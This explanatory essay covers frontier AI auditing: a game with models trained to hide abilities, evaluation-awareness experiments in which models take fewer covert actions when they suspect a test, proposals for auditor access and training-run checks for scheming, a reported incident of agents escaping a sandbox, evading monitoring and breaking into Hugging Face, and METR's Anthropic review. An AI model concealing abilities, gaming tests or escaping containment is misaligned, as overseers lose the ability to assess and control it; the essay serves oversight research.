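The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", although Cedar was hiding more than any other model.

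Reading answers and varying prompts had mostly worked in an easier trial game, although the auditors missed one of the two models that were hiding abilities. In the main game these methods misled them. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, while the three innocent models had quirks that made them look guilty. Maple, for instance, sometimes switched languages as it reasoned. Prompting did give one useful clue, when a different prompt raised Oak's hacking score by eight percentage points. Cedar also shows a weakness of using distillation to make replicas. A student trained on Cedar's ordinary answers would have learned its poor performance but not its hidden ability.

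The activations contained better evidence. The auditors used probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for a pattern in the activations associated with deception. The probes correctly pointed to one of the two guilty models on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors could not tell how much to trust them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied more on the probes.

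Training was the most effective method. A single correct example of a test question was enough to bring out the full abilities of both models that were concealing them. But the same training sometimes improved a model that was concealing nothing, because it learned from the example. A higher score after training therefore shows that the earlier test understated what the model could do with a little help, but not whether the model was concealing that ability. This may not matter to a developer that only wants to measure a dangerous ability, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training before important tests.

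Time also limited the auditors, who never trained Yew and did not try a worked example of a hacking task on Oak. Later analysis suggested that they would probably have classified both correctly if they had. Some false alarms would have remained, particularly for Baobab on science questions. Other techniques, including sparse autoencoders, were tried only after the game, and although some looked promising, the researchers already knew the answers when they tested them.

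The game involved one team of auditors and ten models, counting the trial, so it cannot give reliable rates of success. Both models that hid their abilities in the main game were based on Llama 3.3, and the researchers had deliberately made them do so. A model that came to hide its abilities on its own might be easier to catch if it revealed its plans in its written reasoning, or harder if it resisted the training that worked here.

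Together, the two games suggest that weights alone may not be enough. The successful teams at Anthropic could search the training data. The institute's auditors had no information about how the models were trained, and they did badly even with full access to activations. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast supports the view of Casper and colleagues that auditors need records of a model's development as well as the model itself.

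### Models that recognise tests

The models in these games concealed things because researchers made them. Ordinary frontier models raise a related problem, because they sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, bases its argument on this evaluation awareness. It names models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning has included speculation that they might be in a test.

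Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. They edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This experiment requires more than black-box access because the tester has to edit the model's reasoning before the model continues from it.

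A model may also recognise a test without writing that it does. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. It found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8 per cent. In another analysis with a similar tool, Anthropic found such signs in 16 per cent of the tool's explanations, although the model never mentioned a test. An evaluator who saw only the answers, or even the full written reasoning, would have missed these cases.

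These percentages are less certain than they look, because they come from tools of the same general kind as the probes that reacted to double negatives, and nobody has an independent record of what Mythos Preview "knew". The tools may have raised false alarms or missed cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns it associated with recognising a test, in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. This is stronger evidence because it measures a change in behaviour, but changing a model's activations may affect more than its recognition of a test.

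Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. Where evaluators have reason to suspect concealment, it wants them to have access to the model's activations by default, and to be able to train the model and suppress its awareness of tests. Apollo Research evaluates models as its business and would gain from wider access, but the o3 experiment supports its main point. In that experiment, o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, which suggests that test awareness mostly skews results in the model's favour. A black-box test that catches misconduct is therefore still informative, but a clean result may overstate how well the model behaves.

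Evaluators who depend on the developer for tools as well as access can also repeat the developer's mistakes. Suppose a company finds a pattern in the activations that seems to represent "this is a test", and gives outside evaluators a version of the model with that pattern suppressed. If the company has identified the wrong pattern, or only one of several, its own staff and the evaluators will make the same mistake. The National Academies advise testing shared tools separately, but an evaluator can do that here only with access to the activations and enough time to look for patterns the company missed.

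## Proposals for how much access an AI auditor should have

In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales for AI audits. Charnock and colleagues rank the access a company gives to outsiders who test a model for dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues rank how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both proposals, and several of Brundage's co-authors belong to organisations that evaluate models, so agreement between the two proposals is not independent.

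### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish model access, which ranges from black-box to white-box, from two other things that a company can give an evaluator. They classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, although Casper and colleagues had earlier classified it as white-box.

Information covers the training data, the settings in which the model will run, the company's own tests and its safeguards. A company can disclose a little or a lot about each. For example, it might give a yes-or-no assurance about its tests, describe its testing methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, once received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

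The time allowed for an audit determines how much use an evaluator can make of other kinds of access. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. Seeing output probabilities can make up for some of the lost time, because evaluators then need fewer samples. Documentation, however, cannot replace white-box access when evaluators are searching for a backdoor.

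From these dimensions, Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training methods, the filters themselves |
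| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list and performance of safeguards, summary of internal tests | Tool settings, detailed test methods | Contents of datasets, full test reports, filter thresholds |
| Working days | At least 20 | At least 20 | More than 20 |
| Could detect | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Abilities that prompting alone does not bring out | Hidden abilities, backdoors, deliberate underperformance |
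| Could leak | Harmful answers, outline of the safeguards | Model size and architecture, ways around the safeguards | Training methods, internal parameters, in extreme cases weights |

AL1 gives testers more access than the term "black-box" suggests. They can test a version of the model without filters or refusal training to find out whether it lacks a dangerous skill or a safeguard is hiding it.

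AL2 includes fine-tuning, which was the most effective method in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game with models that hid their abilities. It excludes access to activations, although Charnock and colleagues classify some such access as grey-box. The institute's auditors also got useful evidence from activations, so an AL2 evaluator would have only one of the auditors' two best tools.

Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that companies can reduce the risk further. They consider AL2 clearly feasible. They reserve AL3 for large jumps in ability or for release decisions that depend on the result.

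### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they will comply with the AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Code calls for these evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time, but does not specify what that means for a particular model. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company may meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes".

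They call AL1 best practice because companies commonly give evaluators black-box access before release, and AL2 the state of the art because OpenAI and others have at some time offered fine-tuning, output probabilities or control of sampling. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because, in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

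This makes the legal standard depend on what companies already do. If they all give little access, best practice stays low. Practice also falls short where the Code is specific. The Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. Charnock and colleagues add that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

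Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that the state of the art should now include activations, which would move part of AL3 down a level. It pointed out that the Code's Appendix 3.4 already lists activations and gradients as access a company's own evaluators may need. It proposed parity, meaning that outsiders should get the equivalent of any kind of access the company's staff used in their tests, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

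Parity is easier to check than "appropriate" access because it refers to something the company has done. But a company that tests its own models superficially could meet the parity standard by letting outsiders test them just as superficially.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how sure an auditor can be of its conclusions and how much it must still take on trust, rather than by how much access it has. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that heavy investment began in early 2026.

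| Level | Duration | Access to models | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus raw output scores | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, all models | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All models, with checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

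An AAL-1 audit covers one system. The auditors run their own tests, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people, but they mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They could discover a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the documents that should support it, but they would not discover a second system that nobody mentioned.

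At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read records of decisions, and ask staff in several departments whether practice follows policy. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the public is using the model they examined. Huawei's evaluators in Banbury spent years trying to confirm that the telecoms equipment in use matched what they had examined. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but auditors must still assume that the areas they did not sample resemble those they did, and that the company is not deceiving them.

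AAL-3 auditors may examine anything. They follow major training runs as they happen and account for the company's computing power. If a company used 100 units of computing power and can explain only 70, it might have used the other 30 to train an undisclosed model. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors. The auditors could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as one that tampers with the monitoring equipment.

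AAL-4 is meant to work even if the audited party is determined to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, the hardware produces logs that nobody can secretly alter, and inspectors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control and suggest that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it.

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The AALs do not correspond to the access levels. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model for months and still know too little about the rest of the company to justify AAL-2.

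### Auditing the company, and its auditors

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a company may guard its public chatbot well but protect its stored weights badly, or run an internal research model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. It may also change a filter the week after the audit.

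Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse to plan an attack but help with each step when a user, or a program acting for one, asks about the steps in separate conversations. Auditors therefore need to examine the models, the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions.

The drawback of auditing a whole company is that "this company manages its risks well" is a much vaguer claim than one about a single model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists yet for combining findings about models, hardware and management into one judgement.

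The proposed "auditor of auditors" would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other accounting scandals. It would be a non-profit body whose standards would need the government's final approval. It could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and at AAL-3 it would receive the unredacted reports. In Britain, by contrast, the agency that directed the examination of Huawei's equipment also chaired the board that judged the examination.

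If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as in financial auditing. Certificates would lapse or drop to a lower level when the model or its safeguards changed substantially.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock and colleagues wrote in September that the agents exploited a flaw in their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and that they evaded OpenAI's monitoring and reached Hugging Face's live systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, according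 to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Apollo Research uses the incident to argue that testing only the final checkpoint is too late. The agents did their damage much earlier in development, so even an evaluator with AL3 access to the finished model would have started testing after the break-in. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, made the broader point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

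The timing supports Apollo's criticism of late testing, but it doesn't establish that earlier access to the model would have prevented the hack. The agents got out through a flaw in the sandbox and a gap in the monitoring, so an evaluator who had tested both would have had the best chance of stopping them. Charnock and colleagues therefore proposed in September that embedded evaluators examine whether a company's monitors cover what its agents do, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether the models behave as intended.

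### Training-run assessments

A few weeks before Axios quoted Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed starting audits earlier, during training. It focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo reasons that a fully trained model can scheme undetected only if it chooses well when to do so and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Both conditions may be more likely at the end of training than in the middle. For example, a model might reason openly about deceiving its trainers at one checkpoint, then stop doing so, or stop showing it, a few checkpoints later.

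Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment. In **checkpoint evaluations**, outsiders test versions of the model saved during training. The company can run a fixed set of tests for them and return the transcripts, or let them question the checkpoints directly. Direct questioning is more useful because they can follow up on a suspicious answer.

**Data inspections** cover the examples, tasks and rewards used in training. If a checkpoint deceives its examiners in a test, they cannot tell from the test alone whether training rewarded such deception, but they might be able to tell from the data. They might also find the cause there, and a single faulty dataset is easier to repair than a general pressure to deceive across hundreds of training tasks.

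**Process reviews** examine how the developer responded to warning signs. For instance, staff might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and train it on more acceptable examples. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned to write reassuring reasoning regardless of what it is going to do. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

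Apollo also distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a sentence, such as a detail of the model's architecture. A company can keep bulk secrets on its own machines and limit how much information leaves them, but once an evaluator learns a short secret, only a nondisclosure agreement protects it. To limit the risk, a company could begin by giving access to an old training run, or to the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

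Assessments during training need not delay a release, whereas a test of the final model does. But the case for them rests on scheming probably being easier to detect during training, and Apollo calls itself "very uncertain" about this. It also says that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary development, so even an evaluator with perfect access would not know exactly what to look for. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a first attempt, in which six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying models during and after training.

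### People as well as documents

Accurate documents can still omit facts that an auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors need to know who produced a document and what incentives the writers had. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to interview staff, attend meetings and read internal messages, because these could reveal assumptions and possible failures that are otherwise hard to find. They list as one risk to the company that employees may mention concerns in conversation that they have not raised with their managers, but an auditor would want to hear those concerns.

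To investigate the Hugging Face incident, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had to ask the company's staff how it had put together the datasets they were analysing, and the answers helped them see what was missing and request more transcripts. But talking to staff did not replace other access. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

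More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They would let companies redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

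Miranda Bogen, chief technologist of the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed the letter in a personal capacity. According to the letter, embedded evaluators cannot meet every need for oversight, and companies should also publish more and open their models to a wider range of independent researchers. A few evaluators chosen by the company will miss some of the same problems, no matter how good their access is.

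The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, would give assessors only the minimum information they need, so an assessor would have to justify each request. Charnock and colleagues also favour restricting evaluators to what their task requires, but they base those limits on what an employee doing the same job can see. The company would have to grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would have to tell the evaluator that reason.

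| Proposal | What the auditor examines | When | Main protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues, January | One model | Before release | Interfaces that keep weights on the company's servers |
| Brundage and colleagues | The whole company | Weeks to continuously | Secure rooms, separate audit teams, contracts |
| Apollo Research | One model's training | During training | Limits on data leaving the company, nondisclosure agreements |
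| Charnock and colleagues, September | The company's internal use of AI | Continuously | Company devices, supervision, delays before joining a rival |

An embedded evaluator who moves freely around a developer's office learns more than the audit requires. Charnock and colleagues cite American bank examiners, some of whom must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. Under a similar rule, an embedded evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to leave for a competitor at once.

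Their suggestion of exit clauses, which could let a company withdraw from an assessment before the findings are published, would weaken the whole arrangement. Such clauses might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but they would also let it suppress the reports that the public most needs to see.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no useful help with attacking the safety controllers of a chemical plant. The verifier first has to define "useful help". It could count help as useful if competent programmers succeed against a mock plant more often with the model than with a search engine. A single clear success due to the model's help would refute the claim, even if the verifier had only black-box access, so the level of access matters most when the verifier finds no such success.

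At AL1, the verifier switches off the filters and tests the version without safety training. If that version helps but the public one refuses, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards. If neither helps, the verifier might report that 300 varied attempts all failed. Assuming the attempts were independent and typical of what an attacker would try, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 300 = 0.01). But even with a success rate of half a per cent, an attacker could expect five successes in 1,000 attempts. The model may also have been hiding its ability during the tests.

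AL2 makes rare answers easier to detect. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning an answer with a given dangerous instruction, 300 samples have only about a 3 per cent chance of including it. A verifier who can see output probabilities can calculate that 1 in 10,000 chance directly, but only if they think to look for that instruction. The verifier can also train the model on a few worked examples. If the model still gives no help, the verifier can conclude that a little extra training would probably not help an attacker either.

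At AL3, the verifier uses gradients to search for prompts that defeat the model's refusals, and checks the activations for signs of concealed knowledge. The training data may separately support the claim if the developer removed technical material on such controllers and the verifier can confirm that little got past the filter. Even so, the model might work out an attack from general knowledge of programming and engineering.

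The assurance levels extend the claim to the company:

| Level | What the verifier could conclude if nothing is found | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | These attempts produced no useful help | A better method, or a model hiding its skill |
| AL2 | Light training produced none either | Concealment that resists such training |
| AL3 | Nor did a search using the internals and training data | Methods nobody has yet invented |
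| AAL-1 | The tested system showed no such ability in standard tests | Much of the company's account is unchecked |
| AAL-2 | The model in public use is the one tested, and the company's own tests agree | Other models, or deliberate deception |
| AAL-3 | No known model at the company gives such help | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | The same, even if the company tried to cheat | Unknown ways of evading the checks |

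Earlier checkpoints would provide more evidence. If a checkpoint from halfway through training could help with the attack but the final model could not, the verifier should suspect that the final model had learned to refuse or to conceal the skill.

Some tests require more than access to the model. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about serious, unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether a model can exploit them. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

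## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies so that outsiders could confirm a slowdown. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes what Amodei offered at Anthropic. Evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

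The fullest test of this idea at Anthropic so far is METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

### When METR's access began

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It linked this to Amodei's pledge and to a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They started a month before Amodei made the pledge in his essay, and had completed nine of their eleven weeks when Anthropic made its announcement.

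*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessment is therefore good evidence of what a small team can learn in a few months from a company that mostly cooperates, but weaker evidence of what it could learn from a company with something to hide.

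### The question and the evidence

If AI speeds up AI research, each model can help build the next one sooner, and progress may keep accelerating, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. One danger is that risk assessors would have less and less time to examine each model before the next arrives. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this problem. Brinsa notes that the public version of the company's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold, though still significant.

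METR could compare this with the private version. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody without access to the private version could have made this small correction, and METR could publish it without revealing the underlying data.

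In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

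*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra's comment and METR's list of what Anthropic provided. METR received measurements from pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, the later stage, when it learns from rewards. It also received figures for the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and looked at headcount, employee surveys and informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging service.

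METR did not use the unreleased models and did not ask to. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, it had a great deal of information but no access to those models. This suited the question, which was about Anthropic's rate of progress rather than the behaviour of one system, but it meant that METR had to rely on Anthropic for the test scores.

One of the most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most employees. This date takes the place of a release date for an unreleased model, so METR could put public and private models on the same timeline.

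### How METR measured the acceleration

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
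| Same index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it is less reassuring than it looks. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, and the scale matters a great deal.

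Suppose a company's best score on a test rises from 60 to 80 per cent in one year and from 80 to 95 per cent in the next. In percentage points, progress has slowed, from 20 to 15. But the ratio of right answers to wrong ones rose from 1.5 to 4 in the first year, a factor of 2.7, and from 4 to 19 in the second, a factor of 4.75, so by that measure progress has sped up. Which measure is fairer depends on how much harder the last few questions are than the rest.

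METR similarly had to choose an assumption about the spread of task difficulty. Its estimate varied between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on that assumption, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem will probably get worse because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already answer most questions correctly.

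METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the public models could explain the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to sustain, so an equally skilled outside analyst with only public data would have had a weaker case.

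### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and a gradable result. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace and everything else added 0.2 times. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, the same share means that AI added about a quarter of the old pace.

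METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but it was less sure about other causes. Factors besides AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring had been the biggest. If Anthropic had made unusually slow progress before October 2025, a return to normal would also look like acceleration.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. In the Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, the effect on the company's progress could be much smaller. For example, a researcher might spend five days of a ten-day project writing code and the other five waiting for a training run. If AI makes the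 coding 12 times faster, the project still takes about five and a half days, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast.

One researcher described a less direct benefit. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more of them. This could speed up research considerably or produce a lot of failed experiments.

Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

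### What Anthropic could remove

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with the redaction terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

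"Any non-public information" is a wider category than the three that Amodei named in September, since almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Outsiders will find it hard to check his promise not to suppress unfavourable findings, because it concerns the company's motive and the same paragraph can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing.

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away the secret. The published findings and the withheld evidence compare as follows:

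| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models' abilities | The trend in index scores, including unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes of the acceleration | Growth in computing power ruled out, AI's share about 80 per cent | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| The coming year | No obvious bottleneck | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods that let a developer get the same performance from less computing power. If faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, better methods and data are the most likely causes, so estimates of algorithmic progress would be among the most direct checks on METR's conclusion. They would also be valuable to a rival, because a company that learned how much Anthropic had gained at a particular stage of training would know where to look for similar gains.

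The withheld details about bottlenecks matter because METR's statement that nothing obvious stands in the way is only as reliable as the list of obstacles it considered. If that list were public, researchers elsewhere might be able to name an obstacle that METR had missed.

### What a reader can conclude

METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". How much they should rely on that judgement depends on how often it would be wrong.

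Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's pace has doubled or has hardly changed. If METR would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time when it had happened and 20 per cent of the time when it had not, a report of a doubling should raise the reader's confidence in it to 80 per cent. But if the reader suspects that the data Anthropic supplied would have misled METR into reporting a doubling half the time when the pace had hardly changed, the same report should raise that confidence to only about 62 per cent. The reader can't see the evidence needed to judge which error rate is more realistic, and so has to rely on METR's reputation and incentives.

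Several facts count in METR's favour. It took no payment from Anthropic, and its conclusion was more worrying than the one Anthropic had published in August. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the conclusion probably did not just reflect its expectations. But Anthropic may have welcomed the conclusion, because a finding of rapid progress supports Amodei's call for a slowdown and may also impress investors and customers.

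Even without METR's judgement, the published estimates from the index suggest that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but their range of 1.1 to 2.9 does not establish that it has doubled. The figure of "about twice" depends partly on evidence that readers cannot see, and the 80 per cent share depends on that evidence even more.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. His reading goes further than METR's own description. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

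TÜV SÜD also keeps the technical reports on Siemens's safety functions private. But it judged the functions against a published standard that other inspectors also apply, and any customer who runs them may notice a fault. METR had no such standard. Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. In her view, safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement.

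Reports of the result can also leave out METR's caveats. The summary of an AP story (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the possibility that the real figure is 1.3.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. For its first review, in October 2025, METR received some unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

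METR's most critical review, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research.

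In that case, readers could see the argument METR was criticising, and METR could explain exactly what was wrong with it. The risk report relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

Anthropic had more formal control over another review, published on 20 October, than over the November assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto publication as well as redact any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. But the three reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed far more from the November assessment, for which METR had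 seen far more. A redaction right may therefore seem harmless as long as evaluators see little worth removing.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the replies

Anthropic defends the redactions partly on safety grounds. Its leaders want the industry to slow down, and publishing the methods behind their recent progress could help other companies speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, made this argument on X. Brinsa quotes him saying that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

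This argument is convincing for the details of a training method, but less so for a rough estimate of how much progress came from each stage of training. Such an estimate would be very informative to the public but of little use to a rival. Outsiders cannot judge how many of the redactions removed information of that kind. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

Krywko quotes two people who objected to Amodei's terms before METR had published anything. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical.

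METR published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's own, so Chiodo's objection is too strong if it means that an audit with redactions is worthless. Edwards's prediction looks more accurate, because Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions and METR could not overrule it. In their open letter, the evaluators ask for time limits on such redactions, which would at least let readers check the evidence once it is no longer valuable to competitors.

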